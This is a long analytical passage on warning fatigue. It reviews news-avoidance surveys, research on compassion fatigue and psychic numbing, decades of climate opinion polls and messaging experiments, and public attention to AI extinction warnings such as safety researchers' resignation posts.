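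Fatigue is more plausible in France and Germany, where interest has fallen a little since 2022, but even there the evidence is weak. Each country's sample has about 1,000 people and a margin of error of at least 4 points. After the 2022 survey, the researchers also raised the upper age limit from 65 to 75 in Britain, France, Germany and the United States, so comparisons with that year are not exact.

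### What the 42% means for AI warnings

None of these surveys measured whether people avoid news about AI. In its 2026 survey, the Reuters Institute asked how well the media had covered six long-running stories, none of which was AI: the cost of living, migration, Donald Trump's second presidency, climate change, and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. In the 2025 climate survey, 35% thought the media did a good job of explaining how AI could help tackle climate change, but the researchers did not ask about avoiding AI news.

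Two American surveys of which topics people follow also left out AI. For *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,036 adults in July and August how closely they follow information on 12 topics. Six in ten followed inflation and the cost of living extremely or very closely, and 38% followed the environment that closely. The Media Insight Project's *The Evolving News Landscape* (2026) asked 1,092 adults in February which of 13 kinds of news they follow regularly, and 21% did not regularly follow any.

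The AP-NORC survey still shows why future figures on AI will need careful reading. The share of people paying close attention to abortion fell from 41% in August 2024 to 24% in August 2026, and the share for elections and politics fell from 52% to 41%. The earlier survey took place three months before a presidential election, which may explain much of both falls. The share for the environment was 38% in both years. It had been 43% in 2019, but with samples of about 1,000 people, a difference of 5 points could be chance. If a pollster adds AI to the list and its figure falls after an autumn of many warnings, the reason may be only that news coverage has shifted to other subjects.

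A better survey would borrow from the Institute's work on climate change and ask whether people had seen news about AI in the past week, whether they try to avoid it, and whether they avoid news in general. Without the last question, a researcher couldn't tell people who are tired of AI news from people who are tired of news in general.

For now, the 42% is best treated as a background condition. A large minority of people would rather see less news, so any warning that depends on newspapers and broadcasters has trouble reaching some of them. This applies to reports about pensions and floods as much as to AI warnings. The figure also comes from a survey in early 2026, months before the alarm of September.

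The 42% of people who avoid the news may still see the next warning, because they see some news without looking for it. In 2026, for the first time, more people across the Institute's markets got news from social media and video networks (54%) than from television (52%) or from news sites and apps (51%). Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok come across news while they are there for something else. The Anthropic researcher's resignation post in September could easily have reached people who hadn't read a newspaper all year.

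People may not count such things as news. In the Institute's interviews, younger people tended to separate "the news", meaning politics, crime and business, from the much wider range of things they like to keep up with. Priya could tell a pollster that she often avoids the news, then spend two hours watching a comedian interview an AI researcher about extinction.

Across the Institute's markets, 46% of people get some news from creators (individuals who publish online under their own name), and 27% get some from creators who focus on news. In the United States, the Media Insight Project found that 43% of adults and 57% of teenagers get information about national issues from independent creators at least sometimes.

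But creators are a less reliable way to reach news avoiders than these figures suggest. According to the Reuters Institute, people who get news from creators also use more traditional news than the average person, and only 3% of people rely on creators alone. If a campaigner repeats a newspaper warning on YouTube, much of the audience may already have read it.

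## What research on compassion fatigue found

In 1992, Joinson used the term compassion fatigue when writing about exhausted nurses, and in 1995 the trauma researcher Charles Figley applied it to people who work with trauma victims. Figley called it a "disorder that affects those who do their work well", according to *Transforming Compassion Fatigue into Compassion Satisfaction* (Mathieu, 2007). Mathieu, who trains people in the helping professions, says it involves deep physical and emotional exhaustion, symptoms like those of depression and post-traumatic stress, and a loss of hope about the future and the value of one's work.

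Compassion fatigue is disputed even in nursing. *Countering Compassion Fatigue*, a nursing review, distinguishes it from ordinary burnout but acknowledges that the concept lacks clarity. A nursing professor at the University of Calgary, writing on Medical Xpress (2017), says compassion is usually pictured as fuel in a tank that carers use up, and asks whether compassion fatigue is a myth. Carers also face growing caseloads, paperwork and stress, which could exhaust a nurse whose compassion is intact.

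### From the ward to the living room

Susan Moeller's 1999 book *Compassion Fatigue* popularized the term as a description of news audiences. According to von Engelhardt's *Regarding Distant Suffering* (2018), Moeller examined American coverage of the Ebola outbreak in Zaire, the famines in Sudan and Somalia and the genocide in Rwanda. She argued that a flood of stories without context had left Americans feeling powerless and less able to care. She blamed formulaic and sensational reporting as well as its volume, so even by her account the remedy might be better stories rather than fewer.

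Moeller also described a vicious cycle, according to an essay excerpted on the blog Ethical Psychology. Audiences get bored with constant war and famine, so editors look for a disaster worse than the last one to win back their attention.

The term's meaning changed a good deal when it was extended from nurses to television viewers. A nurse with compassion fatigue has cared for particular people, often for years, and can't leave halfway through a shift, while a viewer has no duty to the people on the screen and can change the channel. We also know that the nurse cared to begin with, or at least did the work, but nobody knows how much the viewer cared before the coverage began. Hanusch, one of the critics von Engelhardt quotes, asks how anyone can tell that people were not always less affected by distant suffering.

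### What the surveys found

Kinnick, Krugman and Cameron (1996) describe *Compassion Fatigue* as the first empirical study of how the idea relates to media coverage and everyday conversation. They surveyed a general sample of adults by telephone to measure fatigue with AIDS, homelessness, violent crime and child abuse. They found some fatigue with all four problems, to varying degrees, in people's thoughts, feelings and behaviour. They concluded that the nature of media coverage may contribute to it.

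They found that compassion fatigue depended on the situation and was not a personality trait. Someone who is sick of hearing about violent crime may still care about child abuse. So someone who is weary of war or climate news isn't necessarily tired of hearing about AI.

The study's definition of compassion fatigue includes both desensitisation and emotional burnout, so it groups people who have become numb with people who are emotionally exhausted. It was also a single survey, so it can't show that people with compassion fatigue used to care more.

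American newspapers and broadcasters had been reporting since about 1990 that the public was losing patience with homeless people. In *Public Knowledge, Attitudes, and Beliefs About Homeless People* (1995), Link, Schwartz and colleagues tested whether support for helping them had fallen. They collected 24 polls from 1987 to 1993 that asked about spending more on homelessness, and found no strong evidence of a decline. In the median poll, 66.5% of people favoured more spending. In polls that asked people to compare priorities, homelessness consistently ranked in the top third.

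Link and colleagues also ran their own telephone survey of 1,507 Americans in 1990. It asked about tax, and also about sympathy, fear and willingness to volunteer. They offered each person $10 for taking part and, when they asked at the end where to send it, recorded who spontaneously offered to give the money away. They concluded that Americans stigmatised homeless people but had not lost compassion for them.

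In 1990 the broadcaster Barbara Walters told viewers that Americans had stopped caring about homelessness. Her claim was based on a survey of mayors' representatives, who were asked what they thought the public felt. Another researcher, Blasi, wondered whether compassion fatigue had affected the leading newspapers instead. The number of printed reports about homelessness had dropped sharply in the late 1980s.

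These results don't contradict the 1996 survey, because a New Yorker might dread another article about homelessness and still vote to fund a shelter. But the polls covered only six years and one social problem, and support for spending is only part of compassion.

Audiences can also lose interest in one long crisis. Birgitta Höijer used focus groups to study how Swedes and Norwegians responded to coverage of the war in Kosovo, and interviewed people about news of suffering more generally. According to von Engelhardt, she found that interest fell as the war went on. But people's responses varied widely, and Höijer concluded in 2004 that her research "opposes, or strongly modulates" the claim of widespread compassion fatigue.

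### Numbing by numbers

People can also feel little the first time they hear a warning. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues have argued since the 1990s that feelings respond poorly to large numbers. In their account of psychophysical numbing, each additional life at risk adds less feeling than the one before, much as the tenth candle in a room seems to add less light than the first.

Some experiments have found that people feel less as the number of victims rises, which researchers call compassion fade or the collapse of compassion. In 2005, Kogut and Ritov found that people reported less compassion for eight identifiable victims than for one. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) measured both what people said they felt and how their bodies responded. They suggested that the decline may begin with the second victim, and they could reverse it by describing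 several victims as a more unified group.

Compassion fade is less reliable than its fame suggests. Published results range from a moderate drop in feeling to a small rise, with some showing no difference. Meier (2023), in *Compassion for all*, found that real online donations contradict the effect.

### Holding feelings back

Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, proposed a different explanation for the drop. Large numbers of victims may be able to move people, but people hold the feeling back because they expect that caring about so many would be too expensive or too distressing.

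They first checked that people expect helping more children to be more costly. Sixty-one students read about either one or eight children in Darfur, a region of Sudan at war, and rated how costly helping would be on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.3 for one child and 4.5 for eight.

In the first main experiment, 120 students read about one child or eight. Half knew they would later have to say how much they would donate, while the others expected only to rate their feelings. Expecting a request for money made no significant difference to compassion for one child, but it reduced compassion for eight. Students who didn't expect a request felt more compassion for eight children than for one.

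That fits the theory, but the study's evidence is weaker than often described. Among students who expected to be asked for money, compassion was slightly lower for eight children than for one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, sixty students looked at one, four or eight children for a minute, moving a slider throughout to show how upset they were. Students who reported on a questionnaire that they control their emotions well were less upset by the larger groups, while those who reported poor control showed no significant difference. Feelings about the larger groups did not surge and then fade, so Cameron and Payne think people stopped the emotion before it developed.

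In the third study, the researchers told some of 112 students to look at the children in a detached way and others to let themselves feel whatever came. The students told to be detached ended up less upset about eight children than about one. Among the others, feelings grew stronger over the minute whether they saw one child or eight, with no significant difference between the two.

In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022) repeated the first experiment with the same text and photographs but about ten times as many people, 1,177 Americans. They did not get the same result. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request for money. They also felt worse after seeing eight.

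The theory's prediction may have failed because the instructions did not work. Well over half of the people who had heard nothing about a donation expected a request for one anyway, presumably because photographs of suffering children look like a charity advertisement. But the prediction also failed when the researchers divided people by what they said they had expected. Those who expected to be asked for money felt more compassion, although the theory predicted they would feel less.

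The team included Slovic and Västfjäll, who favour the rival explanation, numbing, and they argue that the failed replication leaves it in contention. The result seems to count at least as much against numbing, since eight children moved people more than one did. Because the study found no collapse of compassion, it offers little evidence about what causes one. It also did not repeat the experiment in which Cameron and Payne told students to stay detached, which remains their most direct evidence that people can hold compassion back. I think that experiment would still be the wrong one to base a campaign on, because people who feel less when told to may not do so unprompted at home.

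People also give less when they are thinking about someone they can't save. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga reported in 2015 that feeling bad about children who can't be helped reduces the warm glow of helping a child who can, which makes people less willing to help. They called this pseudoinefficacy because the help feels less effective but does as much good as before. For example, a donor who could feed one girl gives less after learning about a boy in the next village whom the charity can't reach.

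### Is compassion fatigue a myth?

David Campbell, who writes about photojournalism, thinks audience compassion fatigue is largely a myth. His essay, outlined in The Click's *David Campbell addresses the myth of compassion fatigue*, traces where the idea came from and asks what evidence would show that it is a problem. To support his view, he says that the writer Susan Sontag, whose 1977 book *On Photography* helped to popularise the idea that pictures of suffering deaden us, later changed her mind. He also says there has been little research on audiences. *Compassionate Horror or Compassion Fatigue?* (2020), a focus-group study of war photographs, cites Campbell on this gap.

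The lack of audience research is a better argument against the compassion fatigue thesis than Sontag's change of mind, which shows only that the idea's best-known advocate had doubts. That lack counts heavily against Moeller. Von Engelhardt notes that she relied mainly on anecdotes, quotations from journalists and scattered opinion polls when writing about the public. The sociologist Stanley Cohen even called the thesis an urban myth.

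Trends in giving don't settle whether people have compassion fatigue. Chouliaraki, a media scholar, observes that aid donations in Britain have been rising while studies suggest that the quality of public engagement has fallen. People may set up a monthly payment and then stop thinking about it.

Campbell seems right to reject the broad claim that years of terrible news have made the public care less in general. Link and colleagues looked for such a decline in concern about homelessness and did not find one. But calling compassion fatigue a "myth" goes too far if it means that nobody tires of a subject. Kinnick and colleagues found people who had, and Höijer found that interest in a single war fell.

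Researchers still disagree about whether repeated images of suffering cause compassion fatigue. *Empathy Cultivation through (Pro)Social Media*, from 2021, cites a sizable literature suggesting that they may, and that they may also lead people to avoid the news. Hoskins, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, argues that saturation with images from modern wars has not brought a new era of compassion fatigue. He thinks that online outrage has become a substitute for having an effect, and that it is easy to mistake rapid liking and sharing for a mass movement. Likes and shares of the Anthropic researcher's resignation post of September 2026 could be mistaken for one in the same way.

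### What carries over to AI extinction

Nearly all of this research concerns real people who are suffering now, somewhere else, and whom the audience could help with money. Extinction warnings concern a possible future harm that would also affect the audience, and that the audience can't relieve by donating.

The victims in AI extinction warnings are hypothetical, so there are no photographs of them, and a reader can doubt that anyone will ever be killed. Someone who feels nothing may simply think that the event won't happen, as Owen did when he laughed at the radio. Compassion research explains little about his reaction, because nobody in the Darfur experiments had reason to doubt that the children existed.

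People who read extinction warnings are also among the potential victims. A mother who reads that AI could kill everyone may fear for herself and her son, which is different from feeling compassion for strangers. Numbing could still explain why the deaths of eight billion people feel no worse to her than the deaths of eight million, but it doesn't follow that she feels little about her own death or her son's. The experiments compared one stranger with several, so they can't show how she would respond.

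Feeding eight children costs more than feeding one, but writing to a member of parliament takes the same twenty minutes whether the danger threatens one town or the whole world. If people hold back their feelings mainly to avoid spending money, a warning that asks for a letter should give them less reason to do so. They might still hold back to avoid dread, which writing a letter doesn't remove.

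Pseudoinefficacy, in which donors are discouraged from helping some people by the thought of others they can't help, may apply to AI extinction warnings in a different form. A law that prevented extinction would save everyone, so there would be no one left unhelped to think about. But a British voter might be discouraged in much the same way by the thought that a British law would do nothing about laboratories in America or China.

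Moeller's vicious cycle, in which editors look for more severe disasters to hold a bored audience, fits AI warnings poorly. A campaigner who has already said that everyone could die can't point to a larger disaster and can only make the same one seem more likely or closer.

The original meaning of compassion fatigue may apply best to people who work on AI risk every day. Like Figley's trauma workers, they can't easily look away, and they may lose hope that their work does any good. They also write many of the warnings, and talk mostly to one another and to journalists who cover the subject. The homelessness polls are a good reason to ask the public before believing their reports that everyone is tired of hearing about extinction.

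## Whether climate warnings wore the public out

Scientists and campaigners have warned Americans about climate change for nearly four decades, and pollsters have asked about it for almost as long. If years of alarm make people stop listening, climate polls are a good place to look for evidence.

The earliest use of "apocalypse fatigue" listed by Word Spy is from 10 February 1992, when the climate sceptic Pat Michaels objected on CNN's *Crossfire* to "science by press release". He thought people were tiring of apocalyptic announcements and that scientists therefore had to hype each one more than the last. The phrase became popular only after two environmentalists used it as a title in 2009.

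### The 2009 essay

Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, founders of the Breakthrough Institute, a California environmental think tank, published their essay in *Yale Environment 360* that November. They began by reporting that the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center there was solid evidence of global warming had fallen from 71% in April 2008 to 56% in October 2009.

Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* gives the later figure as 57%. The 56% in Pew's report is the share who thought the United States should join other countries in setting climate standards, so Nordhaus and Shellenberger may have copied the wrong number. The one-point difference hardly matters in a survey of 1,500 people. Belief in global warming still fell by 14 points in 18 months, and the share who blamed human activity fell from 47% to 36%.

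Nordhaus and Shellenberger argued that climate change is easy to ignore because it seems distant, is hard to picture and has no obvious enemy. They said campaigners had made things worse by responding with louder warnings. To explain why, they cited system justification, a psychological theory that many people need to see the existing social order as fair and legitimate. When a campaigner calls ordinary life immoral and demands sacrifice, some listeners defend their way of life by doubting the science. They added that some prominent advocates had gone well beyond the scientific consensus, which gave people a fair reason for doubt.

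Others made similar arguments at the time. Big Think's *Science and Yale Environment 360 on Climate Fatigue* describes a *Science* article in which Roger Pielke, who writes on climate policy, suggested that campaigners were warning so loudly that important parts of their audience might be tuning out.

Nordhaus and Shellenberger advised campaigners to stop trying to frighten people into accepting radical change and instead offer policies with reasonable costs and clear benefits. They thought voters could back such policies without first accepting the science. The Pew survey gives this view some support, since 31% of people who saw no solid evidence of warming still favoured limits on carbon emissions.

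Despite its title, the essay contains little about fatigue. Nordhaus and Shellenberger wrote that most Americans weren't paying much attention to climate change and almost never named it among the country's most serious problems. These people resemble Tom, who worries more about his rent than about AI, and they can't be tired of warnings they barely noticed. The listeners who defended their way of life were showing reactance. The essay also describes public opinion as remarkably stable over two decades, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings had been driving people away.

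### Whether the warnings caused the fall

Nordhaus and Shellenberger's only evidence that warnings caused the fall in belief was its timing. Confidence in climate science seemed to drop in the years after Al Gore's 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*, when publicity about warming was at its height. To show that the warnings were the cause, they needed evidence that people who had heard more of them lost more belief.

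The fall may also have been smaller than Pew measured. Jon Krosnick, a Stanford researcher whose own polls had shown belief at around 80% since 1997, called Pew's result "implausible" in the Washington Examiner's *Poll*. A month later, ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked Krosnick's question in their own poll and found belief at 72%, down from 80% in July 2008. Part of the difference from Pew's result probably comes from the wording, since Pew asked whether there was "solid evidence" of warming, while ABC and the *Post* asked whether it was probably happening.

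Andrew Kohut, who ran the Pew survey, mainly blamed the recession, citing evidence that it had led many Americans to put the economy ahead of the environment. Moynihan, Langer and Craighill (2010), in *An End to a Means*, pointed to party politics, because the ABC polls showed belief falling by 20 points among Republicans and by only 1 among Democrats.

Nordhaus and Shellenberger replied to Kohut that the decline had started before the recession, because belief had slipped from 79% in July 2006 to 71% in April 2008. But the American recession officially began in December 2007, before the April 2008 figure, and Pew says opinion changed little between 2006 and 2008.

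The party explanation fits the ABC figures better than fatigue does. Moynihan and colleagues suggest that once Barack Obama's election had made climate laws a real prospect, dislike of those laws made some Republicans less willing to tell a pollster that the world was warming. The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to establish whether the opinion about the laws or the opinion about warming came first. Party also can't explain everything, because in Pew's data the largest fall, 22 points, was among independents, and the figure for Democrats fell by 8.

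According to the essay, alarmed advocates drove away a conservative or moderate for every liberal they recruited. But they seem to have recruited nobody in 2008 and 2009, when belief in global warming among liberal Democrats went from 89% to 88% in the ABC polls, although it had little room to rise.

### What happened to concern as the warnings continued

The fall in belief didn't last. Gallup, a polling company, has asked Americans about global warming since 1989, and its latest results come from March 2026.

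| Gallup question | 2008 | 2009 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about global warming a great deal or a fair amount | 66% | 60% | 66% |
| Its effects have already begun | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| News reports exaggerate its seriousness | 35% | 41% | 32% |

After 17 more years of warnings, Americans answer all three questions about as they did before the fall. The share who thought the danger exaggerated reached 48% in 2010, according to Scientific American's *Fear-Based Messaging May Influence Skepticism of Global Warming*. The share who worried "a great deal" fell to its low of 25% in 2011, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*. It had risen to 45% by 2017, peaked at 46% in 2020 and was 44% in 2026.

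A pollster who looked only at data from 2008 to 2011 could have wrongly concluded that climate warnings had worn Americans out. Someone who finds a two-year fall in concern about AI today could make the same mistake.

The gap between the parties has widened, which the totals don't show. Among Democrats, the share worrying a great deal averaged 49% between 2009 and 2016 and has averaged 69% since. Among independents it rose from 29% to 45%. Among Republicans it fell from 15% to 11%, and in 2026 it was 6%. Nordhaus and Shellenberger were therefore right that the issue would become more polarised, though worry has risen much more among Democrats and independents than it has fallen among Republicans. The Republican decline is hard to call fatigue, since so few Republicans were very worried to begin with.

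Gallup's figures don't show that the warnings raised concern, either. Weather may explain some of the increase. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter, the share worrying a great deal was at least five points higher than in the year before. Gallup also suggests that people may be reacting to Donald Trump's reversal of climate policy. Concern about AI extinction might not recover from a slump in the same way, because nobody can experience a mild version of extinction. Serious AI accidents could have a similar effect to warm winters, though.

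In a second long-running survey, a smaller share of people were very worried about global warming than in an earlier wave. The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) found in April that 66% of 1,068 adults were at least somewhat worried and 29% were very worried. The earlier figure, which Zhang reported for the news site Truthout, was 35%, a record at the time.

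People were also hearing much less about the subject. The share who came across global warming in the media at least once a month fell from a high of 57% in 2021 or 2022 to 39% in 2026. If warnings wore people out, a few quieter years should have let them recover, but worry was below its record high. About three quarters of Americans still said they were at least a little interested in stories about the causes and effects of warming, which is some evidence against the idea that editors cut coverage because audiences were bored. That measure counts even slight interest, but it fits the earlier evidence that much of the drop in climate news use came from a reduced supply.

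Americans' belief in human-caused warming has barely changed recently, though some people still say the public has had enough of climate warnings. Hammer (2025), in *The Welcome Demise of Climate Change Catastrophism*, wrote that Americans seemed to be recoiling from climate doom, and cited a Yale survey in which 69% said warming was happening and 60% said humans were the main cause. In April 2026 the figures were 68% and 59%, a change well within the margin of error. In Gallup's poll, the share who thought the news exaggerated the danger had fallen nine points in a year.

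### Pessimism without disengagement

Fatalism may be a bigger problem than boredom. In a March 2026 Pew survey of 3,524 Americans, 62% thought the world's countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up 9 points in four years (Insurance Journal, *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change*, 2026). Among Democrats, the share rose 18 points, to 69%. In February, a YouGov poll (2026) found that nearly half of Americans expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes.

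Democrats are also the most worried group in Gallup's poll, and 87% of them told Pew they supported more climate policy. Many people have evidently lost faith in governments without losing interest in the problem. It makes sense that they became gloomier while the Trump administration was reversing climate policy, even if they weren't tired of warnings.

Pew's question measures a forecast about governments, so it captures only part of fatalism. A full fatalist thinks that nothing anyone does will help. To find such people, a pollster would have to ask whether it is too late to act, whether the respondent still wants action, and, with something like the message fatigue scale, how tired they are of the subject. Someone could easily think it is too late, still want action, and not be tired of the subject at all.

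### Experiments with one frightening message

Polls can't separate the effect of warnings from the effect of everything else that happens in a year, so researchers have also shown people frightening material and watched how they respond. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) ran two studies, one of pictures of climate change and one of icons, familiar things that stand for the whole problem. They found that frightening images caught people's attention well but were generally a poor way to make them feel personally engaged.

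Nordhaus and Shellenberger returned to this research in Roll Call's *Taking Action on Climate Change* (2014), claiming that more than a decade of studies showed fear leading to denial, fatalism and polarisation. They quoted the 2009 paper as a summary of the scholarly consensus, but two studies are too little evidence for a claim that broad. The passage they quoted also includes the concession that shocking images may be "an initial hook for people's attention and concern", which is useful to a campaigner whose audience has never heard of the danger.

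*Apocalypse Soon?*, published in 2011, went further and reported that dire messages make some people more sceptical. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes its two experiments. In the first, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer measured how strongly 97 Berkeley undergraduates believed in a just world, where people get what they deserve. The students then read an article that opened with facts about global warming and ended with apocalyptic consequences for half of them and possible solutions for the rest. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read about solutions became more open to believing in it.

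In the second experiment in *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011), 45 volunteers recruited through Craigslist unscrambled sentences before watching a video of children in danger from warming. Half got sentences about justice prevailing, which were meant to strengthen their belief in a just world. That half came away more sceptical and less willing to cut their own emissions. Feinberg and Willer explain that dire news threatens people's belief that the world is orderly and fair, and that people protect this belief by denying the news.

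The two endings in the first experiment differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered a solution, so the students may have been reacting to the lack of one. The samples were also very small. By the formula given earlier, an experiment with about 48 people in each group has 80% power only if the standardised difference is roughly 0.57 or more, and one with 22 or 23 in each group only if it is about 0.84 or more. Testing whether a message affects people who believe in a just world differently from others takes a much larger sample.

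Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and their coauthors called the 2011 studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people, about 48 times as many as in the originals. They also described the original studies as comparing dire messages that offered solutions with dire messages that didn't. Until a study of that size confirms the 2011 result, it is weak support for telling campaigners to avoid frightening people.

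Well-known findings about climate messages don't always replicate. Before its main test of ten messages, *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* retested three highly cited strategies on 3,216 people and found only limited evidence that they persuaded anyone.

### More sharing and fewer trees

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested a doom message on several outcomes. The analysis covered 59,440 people in 63 countries who took part between July 2022 and July 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" text about the consequences of climate change, designed to provoke negative emotions.

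Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do a tedious task to get real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for every page a participant finished, up to eight, and participants could stop at any time.

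The doom text raised the share of people willing to post by 12.1 percentage points, more than any other message. The researchers put a 94% probability on the true figure lying between 9.8 and 14.6 points. The largest gain from any message was 2.3 points for belief and 2.6 points for policy support. But people who read the doom text planted fewer trees than the control group. The text also seems to have reduced support for climate policy among people who started out doubtful or unsure.

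The doom text may not have discouraged people as much as the tree result suggests. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, while five other messages now increased planting, though the doom text was not one of them. The researchers also suggest that people who had just read about an enormous problem may have felt that planting a few trees was futile, which is how Leila, the librarian who changes the channel, feels about AI.

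In this study, the doom text increased sharing but reduced tree planting. Yet people who were willing to share the post planted more trees than people who weren't, even among those who read the doom text. Both can be true because people who care about the climate tend to share more and plant more, whichever message they read. So even if the people who share also do the most work, a campaigner can't conclude that a message with more shares will produce more work.

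Attention is much easier to count than action, and a campaign that picked its warnings by shares or views would have chosen the doom text.

An alarming message that moves fewer of its original readers to act can still produce more action overall if it is shared more widely. Suppose a campaign emails a plain warning to 1,000 people, of whom 300 share it and 60 write to their representative. An alarming version gets 420 shares but only 50 letters. If each share reaches 20 new people and one in 100 of them writes, the plain version produces 120 letters in all and the alarming one 134. If only one in 400 writes, the totals are 75 and 71. To choose between the versions, a campaign would need to know how often new readers write, which it can measure by giving each version its own link for writing a letter.

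Picking digits out of a page of numbers is also an unusual form of climate action, and fear might put people off that task but still lead them to vote or protest. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured actions closer to politics. The most consistently effective message gave examples of successful climate campaigns and told people they would feel good about taking part. It raised a combined score for spreading awareness (newsletters, sharing, conversations and marches) by 10 points and a similar score for political action by 6. Another message paired frightening predictions with possible solutions, but it didn't come top on any of the main measures.

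The study also counted the letters people wrote to their representatives. In the control group, 41% wrote one. The message that prompted the most letters presented protecting the environment as a patriotic way to preserve the American way of life. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which brings the share to about 47%. Nordhaus and Shellenberger had argued in 2009 that people resist climate warnings that attack their way of life. This result supports that part of their advice better than anything in the 2009 polls does.

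### One message or decades of them

These experiments all measured the effect of a single message or exercise, usually within minutes. Vlasceanu and colleagues asked for material that took no more than five minutes on average. The results are a reasonable guide to how one more dire climate warning affects a reader that day, but they don't show how decades of warnings have affected that reader.

The results offer some evidence that climate warnings had not worn people out. By 2022, most adults in the study had been hearing about climate change for years. If that had left them numb, another grim text should have had little effect, yet it increased sharing more than any other message did. But the researchers dropped about 24,500 of the 83,927 people who completed the study for failing attention checks or the practice version of the tree task. Anyone who was sick of climate messages and skimmed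 the text would have been more likely to be dropped.

These experiments also don't show how long the effect of one message lasts. Goldwert and colleagues contacted their participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to tell whether the effects had lasted. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, Jan Voelkel, who led the study of the ten most-cited messages, compares a short message to a single session of physical therapy, which can show what would have to change but won't fix the problem.

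Only the polls cover decades of warnings, but recessions, elections and warm winters also affect their results. They are still strong evidence that the American public as a whole didn't tune out, because concern in 2026 is near its highest level since 1989. They don't rule out fatigue in individuals. If someone who worried about the climate in 2006 now can't bear to hear about it, but a younger person has started worrying, the totals stay the same. Researchers would have to interview the same people for years to detect this, far longer than the week of daily climate messages described earlier.

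## Whether the public has tuned out AI warnings

Warnings of extinction from AI have been prominent only since 2023, so there are no decades of polls like those on climate change. The record is still long enough to check whether people notice the warnings, whether they believe them, how high they rank the danger, and whether they act on it. The answers differ, and both critics and campaigners tend to quote whichever one suits them.

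### Three resignation posts

Researchers who leave AI companies over safety often explain why on the social network X. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, warned that "the world is in peril" in a post that drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his post passed 100 million views within days.

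The drop of more than 80% between the first two posts might well have looked like fatigue to anyone who saw only those two. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy released a podcast episode on why people had stopped talking about the AI apocalypse. Six months later, Coxon's post drew about a hundred times as many views as Sharma's.

Others had made Coxon's argument before. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier safety-motivated departures or mass statements since 2023, most of them by more senior people. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over safety. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon was much less well known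 and had reportedly worked at Anthropic for between six weeks and a few months (Tenbarge, 2026, *I don't believe AI will kill us all*).

Coxon was a little-known researcher with a familiar message, yet the post attracted far more attention than earlier warnings. This is good evidence against general fatigue, because if every warning made the public as a whole less willing to listen, the post should have attracted less. Some people may still have been tired of the subject. Those who had followed it since 2023 may have scrolled past the post while millions of newcomers read it.

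View counts are also a poor measure of attention. A view on X means little more than that the post appeared on a screen, so one person can account for several views without reading the post. Lichtenberg at one point mistakenly treats 100 million views as 100 million accounts. View counts also depend on which posts the site's software shows people, and they rise when users share a post to mock it. The figures for the three posts cover different lengths of time as well. These problems probably can't explain a hundredfold gap, but the gap doesn't mean that a hundred times as many people paid attention.

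### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public had turned against data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. When Hinton resigned in 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue. By September 2026, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who were already angry with AI companies may have been more receptive to warnings that those companies could kill them.

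The timing fits this explanation only loosely. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, when Sharma's post appeared and got about a million views. In March, 65% of Americans already opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Opposition kept growing over the summer, but by far less than a factor of a hundred.

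The second explanation is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, which leads more of them to repeat it. A cascade can start by chance, for example through which accounts share a post first, and it can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Lichtenberg therefore cautions that the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make the claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

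A cascade would explain why one post reached so many people when a similar one had not, but the theory would fit almost any pattern of views. If few people had seen Coxon's post, one could say that no cascade had started.

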